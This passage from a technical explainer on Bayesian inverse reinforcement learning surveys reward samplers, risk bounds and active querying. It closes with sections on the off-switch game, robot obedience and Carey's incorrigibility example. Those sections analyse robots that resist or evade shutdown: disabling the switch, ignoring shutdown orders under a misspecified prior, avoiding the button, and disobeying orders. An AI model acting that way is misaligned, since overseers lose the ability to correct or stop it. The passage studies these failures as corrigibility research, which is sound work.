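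The last row shows that a flat prior isn't necessarily neutral. A prior that is flat over $w$ puts most of its weight on walkers who almost never take the shortcut, while a prior that is flat over the frequency of taking it does not. Both seem to express ignorance, but they give medians of 4.1 and 2.6, respectively.

A posterior does not remove the ambiguities that remain after unlimited demonstrations. Suppose the goal's reward $g$ is unknown as well, and the observer gives $g$ and $w$ independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Unlimited demonstrations fix $g + w$ at 4.39 but leave the distribution of $g - w$ unchanged. The 90 per cent interval for $w$ still runs from −3.6 to 8.0, and its width comes entirely from the prior. The observer also needs the joint distribution, because separate intervals for $g$ and $w$ would not show that their sum is known.

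In larger problems, the prior can express knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a normal or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and one with peaks at both extremes for planning problems with a few valuable goals. For adventure games, in which a player searches a dungeon for treasure, they used a prior that makes neighbouring states likely to have related rewards.

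### PolicyWalk

The posterior in the ditch example has a formula only because there is one unknown number and one choice. With a separate reward for each of 100 states, the posterior is a function of 100 variables, and even a grid with ten values for each would have $10^{100}$ points. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm moves through the space of rewards so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

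Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a starting reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward, chosen at random on a fine grid.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, find the new optimal policy.
4. Move to the proposal if its posterior density is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and otherwise stay. Record the position and return to step 2.

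Suppose the walker's grid consists of whole numbers. A proposal to move from $w = 3$ to $w = 4$ is accepted 98 per cent of the time, and one from 9 to 10 is accepted 62 per cent of the time. A proposal to move from 10 to 9 is always accepted, so the program spends less time at high values. The program never has to compute $P(\mathcal{D})$, because it cancels in the ratio.

Step 3 takes the most computation. The likelihood depends on the optimal Q, so a new reward may require new planning. PolicyWalk reduces this work by storing the policy. As long as the same policy stays optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, and when the optimal policy changes, a few improvements to the old one are usually enough. Gradient ascent also plans again after each update, but it needed only about 20 rounds to find the ditch's reward, while a sampler may need thousands of steps or more.

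In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. The demonstrations came from one program that had not quite finished learning and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so neither followed the softmax exactly.

The posterior formula in the 2007 paper keeps the numerators of the softmax but treats the denominators as constant, although they depend on the reward. Taken literally, the formula would make the walker's posterior under a flat prior proportional to $\exp(-w/2)$. The nine safe choices would have no effect, and the posterior would be highest for a harmless ditch. Later methods use the full softmax.

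The paper also proves that PolicyWalk approaches its target in a number of steps that grows only as $N^2$ for $N$ states. The proof requires a uniform prior and a maximum reward that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Ramachandran and Amir consider this harmless because an analyst can scale the rewards up afterwards. But at a fixed beta, smaller rewards make the modeled demonstrator more random. If beta rises to compensate, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with $N$.

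### A choice between sampling and gradient ascent

The computation required for sampling has influenced work that builds on MCE IRL. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) wanted a household robot to infer what its owner, Alice, cares about from the state in which she left a room. If a vase stands unbroken where she could easily have walked into it, she probably avoided it on purpose. The likelihood of a reward is the total probability, under the MCE model, of all the histories that would have led to the observed state of the room.

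They derived a gradient method for finding the best single reward and wrote a sampler for the whole posterior. The sampler runs soft value iteration for every proposal, starting from the previous values to save some computation. In initial experiments it was slower and noisier than the gradient method, so they did not test it further.

This is weak evidence against sampling in general, because Shah and colleagues reduced the samples to their mean. Both methods therefore returned a single reward, so the comparison did not measure any benefit of the sampler's uncertainty estimates.

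That measurement would have helped in one of their tests, where a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The gradient method gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on the way to its goal. A weight of zero can mean that Alice does not mind broken vases or that the room contains no evidence either way. In a posterior, a narrow peak at zero would indicate the first, and a distribution as wide as the prior would indicate the second.

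In another test, Alice had put a battery into a toy train. A wish to keep the train running and a dislike of spare batteries explain this almost equally well, and the point estimate included both. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot with the full posterior could identify uncertain preferences like these and ask Alice about them.

### ValueWalk

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning by working in the opposite direction. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes optimal Q-values and computes the reward from them:

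$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

IQ-Learn uses the same rearrangement with the soft Q-function. ValueWalk computes the likelihood of the demonstrations from the proposed Q-values and evaluates the prior at the resulting reward, so it never has to solve a planning problem.

Sampling Q-values instead of rewards distorts the density, because a small region of Q-values corresponds to a region of rewards with a different volume. The exact algorithm corrects for this with a determinant. The correction made little difference in practice, and the version for continuous states omits it.

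The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method uses the gradient of the log-posterior to propose distant points that are still probable. Successive samples are then less alike, so fewer are needed. In one experiment, Bajgar and his co-authors collected a million samples with PolicyWalk but only 1,000 with the Hamiltonian samplers.

They measured how many seconds each effective sample took, where one effective sample is equivalent to one independent draw from the posterior. The second row is for PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals.

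| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, the Hamiltonian proposals make sampling 13 times faster, and switching to Q-values makes it another 24 times faster. On the nine-state grid, tests found no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk.

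The nine-state posterior contains information that a point estimate of the reward leaves out. The demonstrator walked around a dangerous square to a goal in the corner, where the episode ended. Most of the probability was on a positive reward for the goal, but a mildly negative one was also possible if the other squares were negative too, since the demonstrator could then have been heading for the corner to escape them. Several of the rewards had skewed distributions, and some were tightly correlated.

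ValueWalk can also handle continuous states if a small neural network represents the Q-function. On three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, it needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, an earlier Bayesian method, to match the demonstrator's performance. Training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar developed AVRIL for medical records, where nobody can test treatments to see what happens (*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They considered existing samplers impractical for such data. Training a neural network to solve one planning problem can take hours, and a sampler may have to repeat this thousands of times.

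AVRIL replaces sampling with variational inference. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions, here a normal distribution for each reward, and a program adjusts its parameters until it is as close as possible to the posterior. For a candidate distribution $q$, the standard objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\mathcal{D}\mid r)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,P(r)\big).$$

The first term is higher for distributions that explain the demonstrations better. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the distribution moves away from the prior. Maximising the first minus the second turns inference into an optimisation problem, for which neural networks work well.

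The first term still requires the Q-values of every reward that $q$ might produce. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this by training one Q-function alongside the reward distribution. From each recorded step they compute an implied reward, $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, and require it to be reasonably probable under $q$. A weight $\lambda$ controls how strictly they enforce this requirement. They acknowledge that using a single Q-function is theoretically suspect, because it corresponds to one reward rather than a distribution of them.

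AVRIL was also applied to intensive-care records. In one task it predicted whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator, and in the other it also predicted their decision about antibiotics. It was the most accurate of the methods compared on both tasks. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. But the doctors' true reward is unknown, so these data can't be used to test whether AVRIL's uncertainty about it is correct.

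There is reason to doubt that $q$ is a posterior, because a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. In the published objective, the terms that determine the width of $q$ are all sums over the same records, so more records do not by themselves make it narrower. For example, if the implied reward equals the prior mean and $\lambda$ is below 1, the best variance is $1-\lambda$ times the prior variance, regardless of the number of records.

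Bajgar and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments. On a nine-state grid, they used a version of AVRIL that was given the transition probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five states, while samples from the posterior gave standard deviations of 40 to 64 in those states. With $\lambda = 0.5$, almost all the uncertainty vanished, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, the result was essentially the prior. They point out that the AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing $\lambda$.

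### QVIRL

In August 2026, the same group published QVIRL, which combines AVRIL's variational approach with ValueWalk's focus on Q-values. It is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for the optimal Q-value, and a list of numbers that determines how strongly that value correlates with those of other pairs.

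The correlations matter because demonstrations reveal only differences between Q-values. The walker's behaviour is consistent with Q-values of 1 and −1.2, or 101 and 98.8, so each value is very uncertain even though their difference is not. A model that treated the values as independent would either overstate the uncertainty about the difference or understate the uncertainty about each value.

Computing rewards and likelihoods from this distribution requires three approximations. One is needed because the value of the next state is the maximum of several normal variables, which is not itself normal. QVIRL approximates it with a method Charles Clark published in 1961, which takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a normal variable of the same mean and variance.

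The second approximation concerns the probability of an action, which has to be averaged over the uncertain Q-values. No exact formula exists for this average. For two actions whose Q-values differ by $d$ on average, with standard deviation $s$, QVIRL uses

$$P(\text{better action}) \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta d/\sqrt{1+3\beta^2s^2/\pi^2}\big)}.$$

At a beta of 1, a known difference of 2.2 between two actions' Q-values gives the better action a probability of 90 per cent. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 87 per cent, so uncertainty moves the prediction towards an even choice. The training objective takes the logarithm of this average probability, which penalises uncertain Q-values less than averaging the logarithms, as the standard objective does.

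The third approximation is necessary in continuous spaces, where a program cannot compare the reward distribution with the prior at every point. The program compares them at a sample of points instead, preferably including some that the demonstrator never visited.

### Does QVIRL find the right posterior?

Bajgar and colleagues tested the methods on 100 random grids with 64 states each. They gave each method five demonstrations of five steps and used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference posterior. A well-calibrated 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90 per cent of the time, ValueWalk's 89 per cent and AVRIL's only 52 per cent, even though the researchers had tuned AVRIL's $\lambda$ on separate grids.

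A method can have good coverage without learning much from the demonstrations. The true rewards came from the same normal distribution that the methods used as a prior, so a program that returned the prior without using the demonstrations would also have about 90 per cent coverage.

The density that each posterior gives to the true reward is more informative. The log density averaged −2.43 for ValueWalk, −2.44 for QVIRL and −7.57 for AVRIL. The prior, with a standard deviation of 3, would average about −2.52. ValueWalk and QVIRL improved on this only slightly, so 25 or fewer observed steps evidently reveal little about 64 rewards. AVRIL's posterior was much worse than the prior.

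QVIRL's reward distributions were also much closer to the reference than AVRIL's. Its predictions of behaviour were only slightly closer. To match the reference, an average of 21 per cent of the probability would have to move between actions for QVIRL, compared with 25 per cent for AVRIL.

A further test used the posteriors to choose two kinds of policy. One maximises the return under the mean reward. The other is risk-averse and maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the rewards in the posterior. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the best policy for the true reward. The last column uses ValueWalk's posterior for every method.

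| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL performs fairly close to ValueWalk under the true reward but falls further behind in the worst cases. Its risk-averse policy improves the worst tenth by only 0.7, much less than the standard errors of about 3, and earns somewhat less return under the true reward. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. A normal approximation had the same weakness with the ditch.

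The program also used the posterior to decide which demonstrations to request, choosing the state from which the demonstrator would start next. On the grids, QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk over 30 requests, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task, choosing requests with QVIRL's posterior worked much better than choosing at random.

### Atari, and the remaining costs

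Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with IQ-Learn, which returns a point estimate, on two Atari games. Each method learned from 20 demonstrations by a trained program. The last two columns give the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions in games not used for training, where higher is better.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
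|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.4 | −9.0 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.1 | −5.2 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.8 | −18.6 |

QVIRL and IQ-Learn play about equally well, so computing a posterior sacrifices little performance here. QVIRL appears to predict the demonstrator much better, but the likelihoods are not directly comparable. QVIRL's likelihood averages over uncertainty about the Q-values, which keeps the probabilities away from zero, while the other methods' likelihoods are computed as if their Q-values were exact. A confident wrong prediction lowers the likelihood sharply, so making IQ-Learn's predictions less confident might close part of the gap.

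None of the predictions is good in absolute terms. Both games have six actions, so giving each action equal probability would score −1.8 per action. If the figures are averages per action, as their size suggests, every method did worse than that. In that case, QVIRL and IQ-Learn differ mostly in how overconfident they are, which is still useful to know about a learned reward.

QVIRL has greatly reduced the computing time. Each run outside the Atari games took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor, and Space Invaders about 7 hours.

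Specifying a prior for such large problems is still difficult. For Atari, the researchers had to describe in advance which game screens should have similar rewards. Their prior compares screens by small image patches, motion between frames, overall layout and individual pixels, with weights set separately for each game. In Lunar Lander and a driving task, the program adjusted parts of the prior during training, so the prior depended partly on the demonstrations.

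In continuous environments, QVIRL also needs a weight that balances the prior against the demonstrations. Bayes' theorem sets this balance, but training on small batches of data does not preserve it. The analyst's choice of weight therefore affects the width of the posterior, as $\lambda$ does in AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues report that QVIRL is much less sensitive to this choice than AVRIL is.

The analyst also has to supply beta. When Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with wrong values of beta, its predictions from a few demonstrations were best when beta was somewhat too low. This kind of posterior measures uncertainty about the reward, assuming that beta and the rest of the demonstrator model are correct.

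## What one estimate loses when a machine must act

A posterior over rewards takes more computation than a point estimate, and a machine that uses the posterior must still choose a single policy. If its only goal is the highest average return and it will learn nothing more about the reward, it can choose that policy from the posterior mean reward alone.

The argument rests on linearity. How often a policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state, its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, depends on the transition probabilities but not on the reward. The expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, so averaging it over the posterior gives

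$$\mathbb{E}_{r\mid\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Big] = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\;\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)\mid\mathcal{D}].$$

A policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward, so the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest average return. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007. A program can therefore average reward samples from the posterior and plan once with the mean, without keeping the samples.

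Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for a family of ways to combine losses from different states, but their proof works only when the losses are added. Suppose two rewards, A and B, are equally likely, and the machine is judged by its largest loss in any state. In one state, it must choose between losing 1 if A is true and losing 1.1 if B is true. In another, it must choose between losing 1 if B is true and losing 1.1 if A is true. A machine that maximises the mean reward takes the smaller loss in each state, so its largest loss is 1 whichever reward is true. If it instead takes both losses under A, its largest loss is 1.1 if A is true and 0 if B is true, an average of 0.55.

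### The mean is not the best fit

The argument does not support using the number that MCE IRL returns, because that number is a maximum-likelihood estimate, which usually differs from the posterior mean. Suppose a machine must choose for the walker between a sure reward of 1 and a bet. The bet gives a reward of 2.25 with probability 0.8 and otherwise puts the walker in the ditch, for a reward of $-w$. Its expected reward is $1.8 - 0.2w$, which exceeds 1 only if $w$ is below 4.

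| Estimate from nine safe choices and one shortcut | $w$ | Value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.39 | 1.12 | Bet |
| Posterior mean, $w$ flat from 0 to 20 | 4.50 | 0.90 | Sure reward |
| Posterior mean, chance of "safe" flat | 2.80 | 1.24 | Bet |

Under the flat prior on $w$, a machine that uses the best fit gives up a sure 1 for a bet worth 0.90 on average. The posterior mean is higher than the best fit of 3.39 because the posterior has a long upper tail of much worse ditches. The tail shrinks with more data. After 90 safe choices in 100, the mean is 3.48, and the bet is the better choice under both estimates.

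The third row shows that the mean also depends on the prior. Ten observations are too few to settle this decision, and reporting only the mean hides that as much as reporting only the best fit does.

### An objection to the mean

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over all rewards, including infinitely many that conflict with the demonstrations. The best policy for the mean reward can therefore differ from the demonstrator's. They prefer the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the reward at which the posterior is highest.

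Their example is a row of five states with rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always leads to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action is best everywhere, and the demonstrator chooses it in every state. The three zeros are given, and the program has to infer the rewards at the two ends, which lie between 0 and 1. Under the posterior mean, the best policy is to stay at the left end. With a flat prior, it also returns there from the second state. The MAP estimate gives the demonstrator's policy in both cases. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, repeats the objection.

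Disagreement with the record is a drawback if the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's policy, but not necessarily a mistake if the aim is the highest average return. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes errs, so a small record may be weaker evidence than the prior. The version with normal priors also favours the MAP estimate, because those priors peak at the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but cutting them off at 0 and 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54.

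Choi and Kim also compared the estimates on gridworlds, giving both methods the true prior. They measured how much value the resulting policies lost compared with the demonstrator's. The MAP policies lost less on all four problems for which they report both results, with losses between 0.16 and 0.77, while the posterior-mean policies lost between 0.50 and 2.21.

The theorem concerns the exact mean of a correct posterior, so these results do not contradict it. The program had to estimate the mean by sampling, and the demonstrators were optimal rather than Boltzmann-rational. But the results are a practical argument for the MAP estimate, since a badly sampled mean can be worse than a well-optimised estimate of the posterior's peak.

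### Caution

A machine that must avoid very bad outcomes needs more than an average. If the prize in the bet rises to 2.5, the bet is worth 1.10 at the posterior mean, more than the sure reward. But $w$ has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 9.3, and the bet is then at least 0.87 worse than the sure reward. If the ditch is mild, a walker who takes the sure reward misses a good bet, and the sure reward has a 5 per cent chance of being at least 0.79 worse than the bet. A machine that minimises the loss it has a 5 per cent chance of reaching or exceeding would take the sure reward.

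*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) turns this calculation into a test for any policy. The policy loss under a reward $r$ is the return of the best policy for $r$ minus the return of the policy being tested. Its value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. A point estimate doesn't help here, because the policy that is optimal for the estimate has zero loss under that estimate.

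Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample $N$ rewards from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk. The absolute values of the feature weights must add up to 1, since otherwise multiplying the reward by a constant would multiply the loss too.
2. Compute the policy loss under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report a loss slightly above the $\alpha N$-th, to allow for sampling error.

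With 1,000 samples sorted from smallest to largest loss, the 950th loss estimates the value-at-risk at level 0.95, and the 961st is a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on it. The formula for this bound assumes that the samples are independent, but successive samples from PolicyWalk are not, so the true sampling error may be larger.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 81-cell grids with eight types of terrain, using demonstrations of 100 steps. They compared it with a guarantee by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire that holds for any reward built from the features.

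| Demonstrations | Value-at-risk bound, level 0.95 | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The value-at-risk bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98 per cent of trials. Syed and Schapire's bound was in every trial, but it would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. The difference comes from the posterior, which gives little weight to rewards that the demonstrations make implausible.

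In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used the bound to rank three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. They compared this bound with a worst-case bound based on feature expectations.

| Policy | Average collisions | Value-at-risk bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
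| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so the safe policy, which keeps to the right, differs more from the demonstration in lane use than a reckless policy does in collisions. The posterior also uses the demonstrator's individual actions, which show it steering away from cars.

The bound depends on the assumed beta. When a fifth of the demonstrator's steps were random, values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. A beta of 50 often produced bounds below the true loss, because the program then treated the random steps as deliberate.

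Finding the policy with the lowest risk is harder than measuring the risk of a given one. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that Erick Delage and Shie Mannor showed that finding the policy with the highest return that can be guaranteed with a chosen probability is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards, so no efficient method is known. The problem can be solved efficiently if the distribution is normal. Maximising the average return over the worst cases, as QVIRL's risk-averse policies do, also has efficient approximations when only the reward is uncertain.

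### Asking

A machine that can ask for more demonstrations has to decide where they would help, and uncertainty about the reward is not enough reason to ask. At the walker's fork, the safe path is best for every $w$ above −1, so a better estimate of $w$ would not change the machine's choice. It is better to ask about the original bet, with its prize of 2.25, because the sure reward has a 5 per cent chance of being at least 0.59 worse than the bet.

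*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) builds an algorithm on this distinction. The algorithm computes the posterior and the best policy for its MAP estimate. It then calculates the value-at-risk of following that policy from each state and queries the demonstrator about what to do in the state with the highest risk. It updates the posterior and repeats until the highest risk falls below a limit. The analyst can set the limit as a percentage of the best achievable return, for instance 5 per cent.

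A rival method selects the state where the demonstrator's action is most uncertain. On one grid, after the first question, it selected another state beside a blue cell. The walker could not avoid blue from any state on that side, so the answer could not improve the policy. The risk-based program selected a state next to a yellow cell instead. On random grids of 64 cells with 48 features, it reduced the policy loss faster than both the rival method and random questions.

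The advantage of choosing questions by risk over choosing them at random depends on the problem. Brown and colleagues also let the program show the demonstrator a short trajectory and ask which parts were good. On grids where almost every state was informative, choosing the trajectory by risk was only slightly better than choosing at random. In another grid, which had a barrier, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-based ones to bring the worst loss below 0.01. The program learned more from each trajectory when it chose them to maximise expected information instead of by risk, but each choice took 866 seconds rather than 0.01 seconds.

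They also taught a robot arm to set a table. If someone demonstrates by placing a vase in the middle, the vase might belong in the centre, above a cup, or anywhere on the table. The program generated 50 arrangements of the other objects and selected the one where its placement carried the most risk for its next query. Over 100 simulated trials, it placed the vase more accurately than a program that queried random arrangements.

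Seeing more of the same behaviour cannot always replace asking a question. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when goals share a best action, seeing a nearly perfect demonstrator take that action leaves the probability of the true goal below 1. Suppose that only turning left serves one goal, while left and right serve the other equally well. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, seeing one left turn raises the probability of the first goal to just two thirds.

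Recent work also tries to choose questions that people can answer easily. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that a person guiding a robot arm cannot attend to everything. Someone who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop may neglect its distance from people. The posterior from such demonstrations can concentrate on the wrong weight for the neglected feature. Their program first identifies neglected features, then flattens the posterior over their weights while keeping what it learned about the others. It shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

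In simulations with one or two neglected features, this change improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature the robot was unsure about also helped. In the simulations, however, such explanations could make the results worse when there were many questions. The answers then described the neglected feature alone, not how to balance it against the rest. The study also gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so it did not test the effect of errors in that list.

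### Deference

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a machine has a reason to let someone veto its plan. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The plan is worth $U$ to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

Their main result needs four premises:

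1. The robot's only aim is to maximise value for the human.
2. The robot is uncertain about $U$, and its probabilities are correct.
3. The human knows whether $U$ is positive and allows the plan exactly when it is.
4. The robot has no other way to learn about $U$.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise starts from a robot that wants only to satisfy human preferences, is unsure what they are, and treats human behaviour as the ultimate evidence. Acting at once is worth the average of $U$, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the plan is worth the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

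$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad plan. Even a robot that is almost sure of its plan has nothing to lose by asking, because the human would stop it only if stopping were better.

In the original bet, "off" means the walker gets the sure reward, so $U$ is $0.8 - 0.2w$. Under the posterior with $w$ flat from 0 to 20, the bet has a 48 per cent chance of being better. Without help, the machine would take the sure reward and get 1. If it consults a person who knows $w$, it gets 1.15 on average.

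At $w = 3.39$, a machine with only the point estimate values the bet at 1.12. Because it treats the person's agreement as certain, it also values asking at 1.12. If asking takes even a little time or effort, the machine therefore acts alone, although the bet is worth only 0.90 on average under the posterior. A machine with only the posterior mean, 4.50, rightly prefers the sure reward to the bet, but it also calculates no gain from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that replacing a distribution over rewards by its mean is harmless only if the agent cannot learn more about the reward. That condition fails when a person can switch the machine off, because the person's decision gives it information about the reward.

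### When the human can be wrong

The third premise is unrealistic, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who chooses between "allow" and "off" by a softmax. The table shows the value of each option in the walker's bet.

| Option | Using the posterior | Using $w = 3.39$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without asking | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Ask a person who never errs | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Ask a person with a beta of 5 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
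| Ask a person with a beta of 1 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Ask a person who tosses a coin | 0.95 | 1.06 |

Asking the person before acting is worthwhile for a machine that uses the posterior, unless the person is very careless. If the machine uses only the point estimate, any chance that the person will err is a reason not to ask, because the machine treats the estimate as correct and any veto as a mistake.

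If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[p'(U)] - |m|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

where $p(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the plan and $p'$ is its slope. A correction is a choice by the human that differs from the robot's best guess. The first term measures what the robot can learn from the human's choice. The second is what it would lose if the corrections were random. A point estimate sets $\sigma^2$ to zero, so only the loss remains.

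Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In their simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many plans to choose from. The fourth premise also matters, because a robot that could learn about $U$ elsewhere might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

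### Is a point estimate more obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives an argument for the point estimate. In its model, a human orders an action in every round, and the robot infers the reward from the orders so far and decides whether to obey. The orders arrive whatever the robot does, so it cannot gain information by acting differently, and the best robot maximises return under the posterior mean. On average, this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. If the human sometimes errs, it does strictly better, but it must sometimes disobey to do so.

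A robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate is at least as likely to obey the first order it receives as a robot that acts on any other estimate of the reward. If some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one, scaling those weights up makes the order almost certain under the softmax. The maximum-likelihood robot therefore obeys every such order, provided the limit on the size of the weights is high enough. A robot that uses the posterior mean may disobey, because a prior can pull the mean towards weights under which the order looks like a mistake.

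Milli and colleagues also prove that a wrong beta does not change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, although it can change those of the posterior-mean robot. Halving beta doubles every weight in the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. They suggest this may help explain why maximum entropy IRL works well in practice.

These are real advantages early on, but they don't make the robot deferential. It obeys the first order because it treats the order as strong evidence about the reward, and it becomes less obedient as its estimate improves. The result about beta also requires every weight to be free to change. In the walker's bet, the goal is fixed at 1, so the choice can change with beta. From the same record, an observer who assumes a beta of 2 values the bet at 1.56 and one who assumes 0.5 values it at 0.24, so they make opposite choices.

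Missing features caused more trouble in their simulations, which used 10 actions and 10 features. A robot that lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues therefore propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model could have explained that order if it had been the first. If the model often could not, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. The check works because the maximum-likelihood robot responds predictably to a first order, and they know of no equally simple test for the posterior-mean robot.

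### Wrong priors

A posterior gives a machine a reason to defer only if the truth is among the possibilities it covers. If the observer had limited $w$ to the range from 0 to 3, the bet would beat the sure reward for every $w$ in that range. The machine would still have a distribution over rewards, but no more reason to ask than a machine with a point estimate.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm such an error can do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general setting of the off-switch game, a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. In Carey's example, a cautious action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a parameter that only the human knows. The human tells the robot what to do, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so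 that the robot believes the risky action gives either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot is uncertain about the parameter, but both values it considers possible favour the risky action, so no order changes what it does, not even an instruction to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases it loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9 to the average, so the human would do better not to use the robot at all.

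If the designers instead build in a shutdown that the robot cannot override, the human can get 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for whatever it expects to lose works if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit.

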